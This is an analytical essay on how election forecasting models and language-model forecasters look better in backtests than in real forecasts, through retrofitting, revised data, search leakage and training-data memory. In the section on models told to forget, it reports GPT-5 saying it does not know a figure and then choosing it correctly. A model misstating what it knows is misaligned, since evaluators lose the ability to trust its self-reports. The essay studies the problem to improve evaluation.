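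He made a similar change to Abramowitz's model, halving the approval rating as well. The average error fell from 1.90 to 1.70 points, but the median error and the largest error both rose. A modeller could therefore accept or reject the change depending on which of the three figures seemed most important.

Campbell called the differences too small to be definitive, and he didn't search for the discount that fitted best. Theory implied only that a successor should get some of the credit but not all of it, so he used the midpoint. Someone who tried every discount from 0% to 100% would have found an error of 1.46 or lower, and leave-one-out testing would not have corrected for the search.

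State-level models give forecasters more choices. Enns and Lagodny (2020), in *Forecasting the 2020 Electoral College Winner*, predicted each state's vote from presidential approval, the economy and voting history in that state. They also disclosed versions they had discarded, which few forecasters do, reporting that neither state partisanship nor voting intentions improved the forecasts when added.

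For the 2024 version, Enns and colleagues explain how past results settled several details:

- The economic index gives recent months more weight, and they chose the rate at which the weights decline by how well it fitted earlier elections.
- They subtract a constant from the approval rating and set it at the value that gives the best fit.
- They include the third-party candidate Ross Perot's 1996 votes when predicting 2000, because this improved the fit, but leave out his 1992 votes when predicting 1996.
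- They dropped a variable for southern states that no longer added anything in recent elections.

When Kamala Harris became the candidate, the team had to decide whether to use President Biden's approval rating or hers. The model had done badly in 1988 and 2000, when vice presidents were running, so the team tested an adjustment for how much more or less popular each had been than the president. They decided to keep the adjustment if it improved those two forecasts. It reduced the number of states called wrongly from eight to seven in 1988 and from ten to six in 2000, so they kept it.

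This was a clear rule, and they explained it openly. But they used those two elections to choose the adjustment and then also counted them in the model's advertised record. The model called 88% of states correctly for 1984 to 2016 in the earlier article, and 91% for 1984 to 2020 in the later one. Adding the successful live forecast of 2020 would have raised the share to only about 89%. The other two points came from revisions and new survey data.

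The team calls its historical predictions "before-the-fact" forecasts because each uses only data from earlier elections and from the summer of the election year. But the team chose the variables decades after many of the elections it predicts.

### When revision is learning

Forecasters can still have good reason to revise their equations after an election. Campbell concedes that they could be tempted to adjust a model until it would have got the last election right, and says that a model without some stability has no meaningful track record. But he also argues that forecasters can learn something from each election. Before 2000, modellers who started their data in 1948 had only four open-seat elections to learn from. A fifth was a large addition, and ignoring it for consistency would have wasted information.

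Learning and retrofitting look alike in a backtest, because both produce an equation that fits the last election better and both come with a plausible reason. Campbell proposes keeping the old and new versions in use for several elections and choosing between them by their real forecasts. He did this in 2004, when one party held its convention unusually late, by publishing a second equation that allowed for the temporary rise in the polls after a convention. The result didn't settle which equation was better.

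Publishing two versions of a forecast is a good proposal as long as forecasters score both every time. Otherwise, they can remember only the one that came closer. The method is also slow, because it would take a very long run of elections to separate two versions whose average errors differ by 0.13 points.

Congressional elections provide more cases because hundreds of seats are contested at once. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King published several versions of a forecast for every House and Senate seat in 2026. One used only information from before the campaign, with no district or state polls. Another added the generic ballot, a national poll question about which party people want in Congress. A third added all available polls. They said they made everything public because academics learn "by making themselves vulnerable to being proven wrong".

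### Growth figures that change after the vote

Backtests also differ from forecasts because statisticians keep revising the growth figures after the vote. The published growth rate for the second quarter of 1992 was 0.8% that summer, but had been revised to 4.3% by 2014. President George H. W. Bush lost the 1992 election amid reports of a weak economy and complained afterwards that the economy had been booming.

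Abramowitz's equation, as Kayser and Leininger fitted it, adds about 0.46 percentage points to the predicted vote share for each percentage point of economic growth. Replacing a growth figure of 0.8% with 4.3% therefore raises the "forecast" for Bush by 1.6 points, even though nothing about the election has changed.

Kayser and Leininger found that this form of leakage makes backtests look worse, although leakage might be expected to make them look too good. They predicted each election from 1984 to 2012 with four models (three published and a generic one of their own) and three sets of growth figures.

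| Mean absolute error (points) | Figures as revised by 2012 | Usual practice | First-published figures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Abramowitz | 2.54 | 2.24 | 2.27 |
| Campbell | 2.96 | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Generic model | 2.01 | 1.58 | 1.67 |

In the middle column, the forecaster fits the equation to the figures current that summer, including revised figures for earlier years, and enters the newest growth rate. Forecasters normally do this, and it worked about as well as using first-published figures throughout. Using the fully revised figures made all four models worse by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

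Kayser and Leininger suggest that voters learn about the economy largely from news reports, which carry the first estimates. If so, a more accurate revised figure that nobody had heard in 1992 would predict votes that year less well than the first estimate. This explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for it is indirect.

So revised data don't explain why published models look better in backtests than in forecasts, but they do make it harder to judge a change to a model. A forecaster who compares an old equation with a new one after an election has one more result, but also a new version of every earlier growth rate. If the new equation fits better, the forecaster can't easily tell whether the improvement comes from what they learned from the election or from the revised figures. Campbell partly avoids this problem by using, where possible, the figures that were available in August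 of each election year.

### Uncertainty that forecasts leave out

A model that misses by 3 points isn't necessarily bad if its author said such a miss was likely. The political scientists Benjamin Lauderdale and Drew Linzer argued in 2015 that forecasters often leave out much of the uncertainty in their forecasts. An equation's weights are estimates, a different reasonable set of variables would give a different forecast, and a given popular vote can produce different results in the Electoral College.

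The full-credit version of Campbell's equation has a standard error of 1.8 points, which suggests that 95% of results should fall within about 3.5 points of the forecast. But that standard error is estimated from only 15 elections, and allowing for this widens the range to 3.9 points either side of the forecast. The constant and two weights are estimated from the same elections, and allowing for errors in them as well widens it to about 4.3 points.

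That calculation still assumes that the equation has the right variables. The forward test avoids this assumption, at least for elections after each fit, and its root-mean-square error was 3.7 points. Doubling that gives a range of more than 7 points either way.

The choice of error range strongly affects the stated probability of winning. Suppose a model forecasts 53% of the vote for the president's party. The party's chance of winning the popular vote is 95% if the typical error is 1.8 points, but 79% if it is 3.7 points.

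*Forecasting the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020) reports that a model based on leading economic indicators and polls gave Donald Trump 45% of the two-party vote and a 4% chance of winning. Enns and Lagodny gave him nearly the same share, 45.5%, but a chance of about 40%. They ran 70,000 simulations that allowed for errors in the weights, the model's past misses and uncertainty about the economy. They also forecast the result state by state, so Trump could win without the popular vote.

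Trump lost, so the forecast that gave him a 4% chance has the better Brier score, 0.002 against 0.16. But he won 47.7% of the two-party vote, and Biden carried Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each. A 4% chance looks too low for an election that close. In any single election, the forecast most confident in the eventual winner gets the best score, so overconfidence can go unnoticed for several elections.

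### The forecasts of 2016, 2020 and 2024

Abramowitz's model favoured Trump to win the popular vote in 2016, according to the University of Virginia's Center for Politics. Trump lost the popular vote but became president. Kyle Kondik, an analyst at the centre, argued that the political science models had still done well as a group because they had predicted a very close popular vote months in advance.

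For 2020, Abramowitz switched to forecasting the electoral vote and used only elections in which the president was running. He explained in another Center for Politics article that the electoral vote decides who wins, and that the popular-vote winner had lost it in two of the previous five elections. He announced the change before the election, so nobody could accuse him of choosing what to forecast after seeing the result. His sample was smaller, because presidents had run in only 11 elections from 1948 to 2016.

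The 2024 special issue gives a fuller record. Its editors received 26 papers and accepted 18, of which 12 forecast the presidential vote. Readers therefore knew before election day how many forecasts there were, a number missing from most famous track records. Five of the national vote share forecasts rely mainly on the economy or on presidential approval. *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*, from East Carolina University, puts Harris's final share of the two-party vote at 49.2%.

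| Model | Forecast for Harris (%) | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lockerbie, economic expectations | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| Enns and colleagues, state approval and economy | 49.7 | 0.5 |
| Tien and Lewis-Beck, political economy | 48.1 | 1.1 |
| Algara and others, approval and party brands | 47.2 | 2.0 |
| Saeki, economy and partisanship | 52.4 | 3.2 |

The models missed by 1.4 points on average, which is "quite accurate" by Campbell's standard. Opinion polls taken much later did about as well. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) reports an average miss of 2.6 points for the national polls. That figure appears to refer to the gap between the candidates, so the miss in one candidate's share would be about 1.3 points. A guess of a tie would have missed by 0.8 points, and only Lockerbie's model and that of Enns and colleagues did better.

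The university announced that Brad Lockerbie had "nailed it again". His forecast was the closest of the ten in the issue that gave Harris's two-party vote share or the figures needed to calculate it. If ten independent forecasts each have a typical error of 2.5 points, the closest will miss by about 0.3 points on average, so one of them was likely to be very close. In 2004, Lockerbie's model was one of the three that missed by more than 4.5 points.

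Enns and colleagues have the stronger recent record because it covers two elections and many states. In 2020 their model correctly predicted 49 states and Washington, DC, missing only Georgia. Assuming that each state would vote for the same party as in 2016 would have missed five. In 2024 they forecast 226 electoral votes for Harris, exactly what she received. Their equation involved many choices, but it has done well on results they couldn't have known, which supports Campbell's view that revising a model can improve it.

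### The 2026 midterms

Forecasters also test similar ideas on midterm elections for Congress. On 15 October 2026, *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) reported that every forecaster in that year's special issue expected the Democrats to take the House, and that most expected a narrow Republican win in the Senate. The Democrats won both. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) put them at 255 to 260 House seats.

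A very simple equation came close. The newsletter smotus had published this one well before the vote:

change in seats = −49.9 + 5.3 × income growth + 1.2 × approval − 0.2 × seats held

With presidential approval at 39% and 218 Republican seats, income growth of 1% gives a loss of about 41 seats, leaving 177. The match is partly luck, because growth was still unknown when the newsletter appeared and the weights are heavily rounded. Rounding in the last weight alone could change the answer by 11 seats.

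In *Forecasting a Democratic Resurgence?*, Algara, Hale and colleagues (2026) tested their model on 34 past elections for each chamber, using only information from before each election. They then forecast 196 Republican seats in the House, with a 95% range from 160 to 221. That was 16 to 21 seats too many, but well within the range. In the Senate they forecast 51 Republican seats and a 55% chance of Republican control, but noted that other versions of the model forecast a Democratic majority. Disclosing this was useful to readers, but the headline forecast should be the one scored, because a forecaster who gets credit for either outcome can't be wrong.

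Abramowitz's model was more successful in the Senate. *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House* used only the generic ballot and the number of seats the president's party was defending. His editors warned that the model gave Democrats much better chances in the Senate than a seat-by-seat analysis would suggest, and their own ratings were more cautious.

In *A District-Level Forecast of the 2026 U.S. House of Representatives Midterm Elections*, Enns, Farah and colleagues (2026) gave the Democrats a nine-in-ten chance of winning the House and reported that their model would have called 96% of races since 1996 correctly. Much of that accuracy doesn't come from fundamentals, because House incumbents usually win more than nine races in ten and one of the model's inputs is experts' judgement of who will win each seat. Their abstract proposes using the model's historical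 accuracy to understand any unexpected outcomes. The 2024 article similarly said that a Harris victory would mean she had overcome "extremely challenging fundamentals". A surprising result could mean either that the campaign was unusual or that the model was less accurate than its backtest, and a forecaster who assumes the backtest is right has ruled out the second explanation in advance.

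## Language models that may already know the result

In the backtests described so far, only the modeller knew who had won. An equation built from growth and presidential approval contains nothing about 2016 except the figures someone entered. A language model's training text, by contrast, includes years of news and argument about past elections. When a researcher asks it to "predict" the 2016 election, a correct answer may only repeat the result from that text. Leave-one-out testing is impractical here. Refitting an equation without 2016 takes a second, but removing 2016 from a language model would mean filtering its training text and training it again.

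Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak into a test through a search engine, or through questions written or selected after the event, as well as through the model's memory. They think it is best to ask about future events and wait for the answers, but that can take months or years, and developers want to compare new models immediately.

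### Results remembered from training

Researchers usually guard against this by testing a model only on events after its training cutoff, the date when its training data should end. Paleka and colleagues point out that companies publish this date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that a test is clean. Some cutoffs cover only the main training run, and the ratings of answers that companies later collect from people can add a little newer information.

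OpenAI gives October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for the August 2024 version of its GPT-4o model. Researchers asked the model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because October newspapers were already discussing a November visit. But a tester who saw only the first reply would have concluded that the model had no information about the meeting.

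Companies also attach standing instructions to their chatbots, and these can contain news. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly included news of Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. Anyone who backtested the 2024 election through that chatbot would have given the model the name of the winner.

A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff, as long as the company doesn't change the model or its instructions afterwards. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, but companies now release models so soon after the cutoff that the two rules are becoming much the same. Either rule leaves very few elections to test on. A model released in August 2024 can be tested cleanly on that year's presidential election, but one released in 2025 can't be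 tested on a presidential election until 2028.

### Telling a model to forget

Some researchers tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The model had to choose a value and label it as either a known outcome or a prediction. The researchers then repeated each question with an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023."

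| Model | Claims to know, no date given (%) | Claims to know, past date given (%) | Correct, no date given (%) | Correct, past date given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 1 | 76 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 4 | 43 | 44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 | 46 | 44 | 43 |

(Guessing would give about 27% correct answers. The accuracy figures leave out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.)

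Adding a past date to the question nearly eliminated GPT-5's claims to know outcomes but only slightly reduced its number of correct answers. When asked to predict Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, it responded that it did not know the figure but correctly chose $55.51 from four options.

A backtest would count that answer as a successful forecast. On dated questions about the period its knowledge covers, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For later periods, its accuracy was 39%.

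Asking the model which outcomes it knows and dropping those does not solve the problem. GPT-5 said it did not know 46% of the facts from before its knowledge cutoff, but when asked only for the values, it got 75% of them right. For facts from after the cutoff, it got 33% right.

The stated cutoff can also be later than the real one. Meta gives December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B, but the model's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing on events after mid-2021. A tester who trusts the stated date will exclude some usable data, which is a less serious mistake than testing on results the model has seen.

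These are financial facts, and elections may differ, but the winners of national elections appear in far more text than Intel's share price. Telling a model to ignore everything after a given date is therefore unlikely to work better for elections. A model trained only on text from before the election would avoid the problem. Qian and colleagues tried three families of such models, with training text ending between 2014 and 2022. All were small and did little better than guessing both before and after their training cutoffs, so they can't yet replace a modern model.

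### Old pages with new information

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, the researcher restricts the search to pages dated before the event. But publishers often edit a page without changing its date. A candidate's profile dated 2023 may now include their 2024 win.

Even an unedited page can leak information through its place in the search results, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, including an explanation of the Electoral College. Few people associated the date with politics before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Similarly, a search for "Republican candidates" among pages from 2015 might rank pages about Trump higher than a search engine would have in 2015.

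These were selected examples. To find out how common the problem is, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026) searched for pages dated before the opening of each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They fetched about 100 pages per question from Google, then did the same with DuckDuckGo. A language model rated how much each page revealed about the answer. Its ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the others differed by one grade.

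On Google, at least one page revealed the answer outright for 41% of the questions, and at least one gave a strong hint or better for 71%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 55% and 81%. They found four causes:

- **Edited pages.** A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer stories.** An article from 2016 was clean, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
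- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

Election coverage has all of these. A list of a country's prime ministers that runs to the present gives away several elections at once.

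They then measured the effect on forecasts by giving a language model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page containing the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Clean pages only | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a strong hint or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
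| Pages with the answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. About five leaking pages more than halved the model's Brier score, while more than seventy clean pages barely improved it compared with having no pages. On these questions, a researcher who compared a model with and without a date-limited search could have credited the search with an improvement that came almost entirely from leakage.

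The effect on a whole backtest would be smaller, because all 93 of these questions had a page that revealed the answer, and the model did not have to find it among dozens of clean ones. If the 41% of questions with a revealed answer improved by this much and the others did not improve, the average Brier score would fall from about 0.24 to 0.19, which would still make a forecaster with almost no skill look useful.

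Date-limited searches are more likely to return later information when the event is older. For questions that opened in 2021, 46% of the pages from Google contained later information, compared with 27% for those that opened in 2025. The share may well be higher for a search about the 2016 election. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved before the event. Those pages can't contain later information, but a modern search engine may still use it to rank them.

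### Questions that give away the answer

A model can infer the answer from the question itself, even with no memory of the event and no web access. Paleka and colleagues compare this to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no.

A backtest that includes only questions with known answers can reveal those answers. Suppose that in 2026 a researcher collects old questions, including "Will the prime minister leave office before 2030?" The answer can be known by then only if the prime minister has already left, so it must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had this flaw, as did at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues. The remedy is to keep a question only if either answer could have been known by the time of the test.

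Writing the questions after the event causes a larger problem. News reports mostly describe things that happened, so questions based on them tend to concern events that someone thought worth reporting. One automatically generated question, which nobody would have asked in advance, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. It came from a dataset by Dai and colleagues. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective. Simple classifiers could answer the dataset's yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy by picking up patterns in the questions.

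The wording of an election question can reveal later events without looking odd. "Will Kamala Harris beat Donald Trump in 2024?" is a fair question for a forecast dated September 2024, but in a backtest dated January 2024 it reveals that Biden will not be the Democratic candidate.

Elections also allow a forecaster to gamble. Suppose a test has 100 questions about American policy in 2025, to be answered as if from 2023, and every answer depends on who wins the presidency. A forecaster who gives each side an even chance gets a Brier score of 0.25, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. One who assumes a Republican win and answers with complete confidence scores either 0 or 1. That averages 0.5, which is worse, but it comes with an even chance of a perfect score. If several teams gamble on different winners, one of them will top the ranking because a single lucky guess made all 100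 of its answers correct.

A language model may also repeat other people's forecasts. Using polls, betting odds and expert predictions from before the vote is not leakage, but a model that uses them and only matches their accuracy has not shown any forecasting ability of its own. The fair baseline is the polling average or the betting-market price from the same date.

### Measuring the jump at the training cutoff

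A model that remembers results should be more accurate on events before its training cutoff than on events after it, so many testers check for leakage by comparing the two. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check gives false alarms. A model legitimately has more information about events close to its cutoff, and that information goes out of date. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale.

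They also prove that it is impossible to tell from a backtest alone how much leakage has inflated a score. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on events before its cutoff. Its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.10, which would mean no inflation, to 1, which would mean inflation of 0.90. Adding more questions of the same kind does not narrow that range, because the scores on them reflect the same mixture of skill, recent knowledge and memory.

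A language model's training cutoff date can be used to check whether the model already knew the results. Its ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, but its memory of results should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date is a sign of leakage. The questions may also happen to get harder at that point, so the researchers subtract the change in a comparison model's error on the same questions. For example, if a model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 to 0.20 at its cutoff while the comparison model's worsens from 0.18 to 0.19, the estimated jump is 0.07.

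OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose cutoff was December 2025, had a jump of 0.078 (95% range 0.057 to 0.124) when compared with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the answers existed. This estimate rests on 399 questions, only 60 of them on one side of the cutoff. The method is not very precise, since it also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no cutoff fell. In a second comparison, with models from other companies, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034 and not statistically significant. The three other leading models in that comparison had no significant jump at their own cutoffs, although the comparison could have missed inflation smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

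To test the method, Zhang and Stadie created leakage on purpose. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, plus invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. Only the first copy's reports stated the results. One report per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063.

The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, but the true average inflation was only 0.024. Most of the planted answers were "no", so the model had also learned to favour "no", which worsened its scores on later questions and made the jump larger. Adding the figure of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 to each of its earlier scores would therefore not be a reliable way to correct them.

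When a tester can estimate the average inflation before the cutoff, the correction itself is simple:

adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + inflation

One way to estimate how much knowing the result inflates a model's accuracy is to compare its change in accuracy with that of a clean model whose ordinary knowledge fades at the same rate. The estimate depends on which clean model is used. With GPT-5 as the comparison, Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation in any of five models. Replacing it with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate for their main model to 0.055. They had picked GPT-5 by a rule fixed in advance, so they could not choose the comparison model based on the estimate it produced.

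They also work out why a faint memory can be worth a lot. Suppose leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value towards the actual result. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares it, so

inflation = honest Brier score × (1 − (1 − w)²)

If a model with no memory of the result would have given Trump a 40% chance in 2016, its Brier score would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. If the forecast without memory had been 95%, perfect memory could have improved the score by only 0.0025.

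Leakage therefore helps most on surprising results. In the experiment with planted reports, the gain on the hardest fifth of questions was about 13 times the gain on the easiest fifth. In an election backtest, a model that appears to predict the famous upsets deserves the most suspicion, though upsets are also what forecasters most want to predict.

The jump method can't correct a backtest of presidential elections. It needs dozens of questions from shortly before and after the cutoff, and at most one presidential election falls within a few months of any cutoff. Counting each state separately doesn't help, since all the states vote on the same day.

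### Simulated voters in the Czech Republic

Language models can also forecast an election indirectly, by simulating individual voters. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* used this method for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. The researchers turned ten facts about each of 3,880 Czech adults in a survey into a short description in Czech. One man was 43, lived in a village near Beroun, worked full time and was not much interested in politics. The description ended with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:" and the model gave the probability that he had voted at all and, if he had, the probability that he chose each party.

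The researchers estimated the national result by multiplying each person's chance of voting by their chance of choosing each party and adding up the products, so likely voters counted for more. Suppose one person has an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing party A, and another has a 40% chance of voting and a 25% chance of choosing it. Party A gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5 expected votes out of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, or about 42%.

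The simulated results came close to the official ones. But the four models had stated training cutoffs of October 2023 or June 2024, two years or more after the vote, and the description named the election. As a test of forecasting, the simulation has the same weakness as asking the models who won, because they may already have learned the result. The researchers say the work's contribution is not predictive, and present it as a way to study what language models have absorbed about society.

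To check whether the models remembered the election, they asked each one for the turnout and result without describing any voter, and also asked it to answer as an unspecified Czech resident, ten times each. If the direct answer is as accurate as the simulation, the personal details may have added nothing. A poor direct answer would be some evidence against memory, but not proof, because GPT-5 often had the right value for facts it said it did not know. The training text may also include reports of how pensioners or graduates voted in 2021, so even realistic differences between groups could come from memory.

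A model with access to the result can still produce an unrealistic simulation. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, assigned 61% of the respondents a zero probability of having voted, although turnout was about 65%.

### Matching-LLM and the 2024 election

A simulation finished before the vote avoids the problem of memory. Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Matching-LLM*, ran theirs by 30 October 2024 and posted the first version of their paper on 3 November, two days before the American presidential election. They used GPT-4o without web search and gave it descriptions of 6,571 people from a 2020 election survey. The model chose between Trump and Harris for each person. The researchers then combined the simulated share in each state with the state's average result in 2016 and 2020:

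forecast = h × past results + (1 − h) × simulated votes

In the current version, h is 0.82, so the language model supplies 18% of the forecast. The paper compares the combined forecast with each of its two components.

| Forecast for 2024 | Republican electoral votes (actual: 312) | Error | Wrong winners, out of 50 states and Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters alone | 319 | 7 | 8 |
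| Average of 2016 and 2020 alone | 291 | 21 | 2 |
| Combination | 310 | 2 | 2 |

The predicted total of 310 electoral votes is very close to the actual result, but the state results are less impressive. Averaging the results of two past elections, without a language model, called 49 of 51 contests correctly, missing Michigan and Nevada. Adding the simulated votes corrected Michigan but got New Hampshire wrong, so the score was still 49.

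The mistake in New Hampshire brought the total closer to the truth. The combination wrongly gave Nevada's six electoral votes to Harris and New Hampshire's four to Trump, so the errors partly cancelled. With New Hampshire right, the Republican total would have been 306 and the error would have been 6. Errors also partly cancelled when the simulated voters were used alone. They got eight states wrong, worth 63 electoral votes, yet the total was off by only 7.

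The past results for New Hampshire favoured the Democrats by almost 4 points on average. The simulated voters made up 18% of the forecast, so to reverse that lead they must have favoured Trump by more than 17 points. Harris won the state by about 3. A national sample of this size probably includes only a few dozen people from New Hampshire, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that small state samples are a weakness.

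They had used the 2020 election to choose the weight. GPT-4o's training data covered that election, but the simulated vote shares still had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 13.9 points. The error was 3.6 points using past results alone and 3.3 using the best combination. So having the result in the training data did not make the simulated voters accurate, and adding them to past results improved the predictions only slightly. For 2020, the weight of 0.82 gave an error of 39 electoral votes and got four states wrong, which suggests that the error of 2 in 2024 was due in good part to luck.

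### What changed after the vote

The first version of *Matching-LLM* used a weight of 0.80. The current version reports that 0.80 and 0.82 give the same winner in every state and the same total of 310, so the main forecast still counts as one made in advance. The explanation for 0.82 came later. The researchers found that a weight of 0.90 minimised the squared error for 2020. They then redrew the 51 state results at random 10,000 times to see how much this best weight varied, and got a 95% range from 0.82 to 0.97. They used the bottom of the range to give the language model more influence in an election with a new pairing of candidates.

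That is a possible reason, but researchers usually take the best-fitting weight, and the top of the range would have been just as consistent with the 2020 data. Measuring absolute instead of squared errors moves the bottom of the range to 0.85. The calculation did not use the 2024 results, but by then anyone could check each weight against them. The published forecast did not become more accurate, since the predicted winners stayed the same. But the current account of how the method works differs from the one the researchers posted before the vote, and they state that they did not pre-register any of their studies.

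The second version appeared on 11 February 2025, twelve days before the German federal election. It needed a different method because Germany has several large parties. Jiang and colleagues simulated the votes of 3,965 people from a 2021 survey, then multiplied each party's share by a correction factor. They had calculated these factors by comparing simulations of the 2017 and 2021 elections with the real results. If the simulations had given a party twice its real support in those years, its factor would be about a half. GPT-4o's training data covered the 2017 and 2021 elections but not the 2025 one. If training on those results had made the earlier simulations more accurate, the corrections would have been too small for 2025.

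The current version compares the forecast vote shares with the parties' shares of seats. The official vote counts allow two other comparisons.

| Party | Forecast (%) | Seats (%) | Votes, these six parties only (%) | All votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 33.1 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| Alternative for Germany | 23.9 | 24.1 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| Social Democrats | 19.6 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
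| Greens | 15.2 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| The Left | 4.5 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Free Democrats | 3.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | – | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The fairest comparison is with votes for the six parties, because the forecast shares add up to 100%. Using seats instead hardly changes the average error, but it makes the forecast for the three largest parties look better by reducing their largest error from 1.6 points to 0.5.

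The researchers explain that they left out smaller parties that did not enter parliament, but their forecast included the Free Democrats, who did not enter parliament either. It left out the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a new party that had split from The Left. The alliance won 4.98% of the vote, more than the Free Democrats and just short of the 5% needed for seats. Nobody could have been sure on 10 February, when the simulations were complete, that it would miss the threshold. This resembles the Pirate Party problem in the German Twitter study, except that here the researchers had fixed the list of parties before the vote.

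The forecast was still fairly good, missing by 2.1 points on average, compared with about 7 for repeating the 2021 result. But by October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, German polls showed the Alternative for Germany above 20% and the Social Democrats far below their 2021 result, so the model could have learned of the change from reports of polls. The largest error was for The Left, which rose in the polls only in the last weeks of the campaign. A proper test would compare the simulated voters with those 2023 polls as well as with the previous election.

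The current version also forecasts the 2026 US Senate election, using two newer models, DeepSeek and GPT6-luna, and descriptions of 31,341 people. It keeps the weight of 0.82, although that came from a presidential election, and the only past results it uses are from the 2020 Senate election. Both combined forecasts gave the Republicans 52 seats and the Democrats and their allies 48. The simulated voters alone also produced Republican majorities, 51 to 49 with DeepSeek and 52 to 48 with GPT6-luna. All four forecasts were wrong about control of the Senate, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, as the law firm WilmerHale reported that month in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

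The method put 82% of the weight on results from six years earlier, so it could hardly have predicted a large swing. If a Republican had won a state by 10 points in 2020, the simulated voters would have had to favour the Democrat by more than 45 points to change the predicted winner. In Texas, both sets of simulated voters preferred the Democrat, but the combined forecasts still predicted a Republican win.

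## Registering a forecast before the vote

A forecaster who publishes before the vote cannot adjust the forecast to fit the result. Pre-registration also fixes the question, the method and the scoring rule, so nobody can change them later without being noticed. Matching-LLM, by contrast, had dated forecasts but no registered method.

### Does the date matter?

Suppose one modeller published an equation years ago, and it then predicted three elections to within 2 points. Another modeller found the same equation last week by fitting it to those three elections. The equation and its errors are the same in both cases, so it isn't obvious why anyone should trust one modeller more than the other.

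In the 1840s, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill debated whether predicting a result supports a theory more than explaining a result already known (*Prediction versus Accommodation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). Whewell held that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists much.

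In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary." He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, such as a theory, while someone who builds a hypothesis to fit the data may not. For example, the theory of retrospective voting supports a model that uses economic growth, but no theory supports Gary Smith's model, which uses city temperatures. On Keynes's view, the growth model deserves more trust because of the theory, and it would deserve the same trust even if its author had known every result.

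The philosopher Colin Howson added an example in which fitting known data is plainly fine. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and gets 620 black ones. They conclude that about 62% of the tickets are black. They built this hypothesis to fit the data, and the data support it very well.

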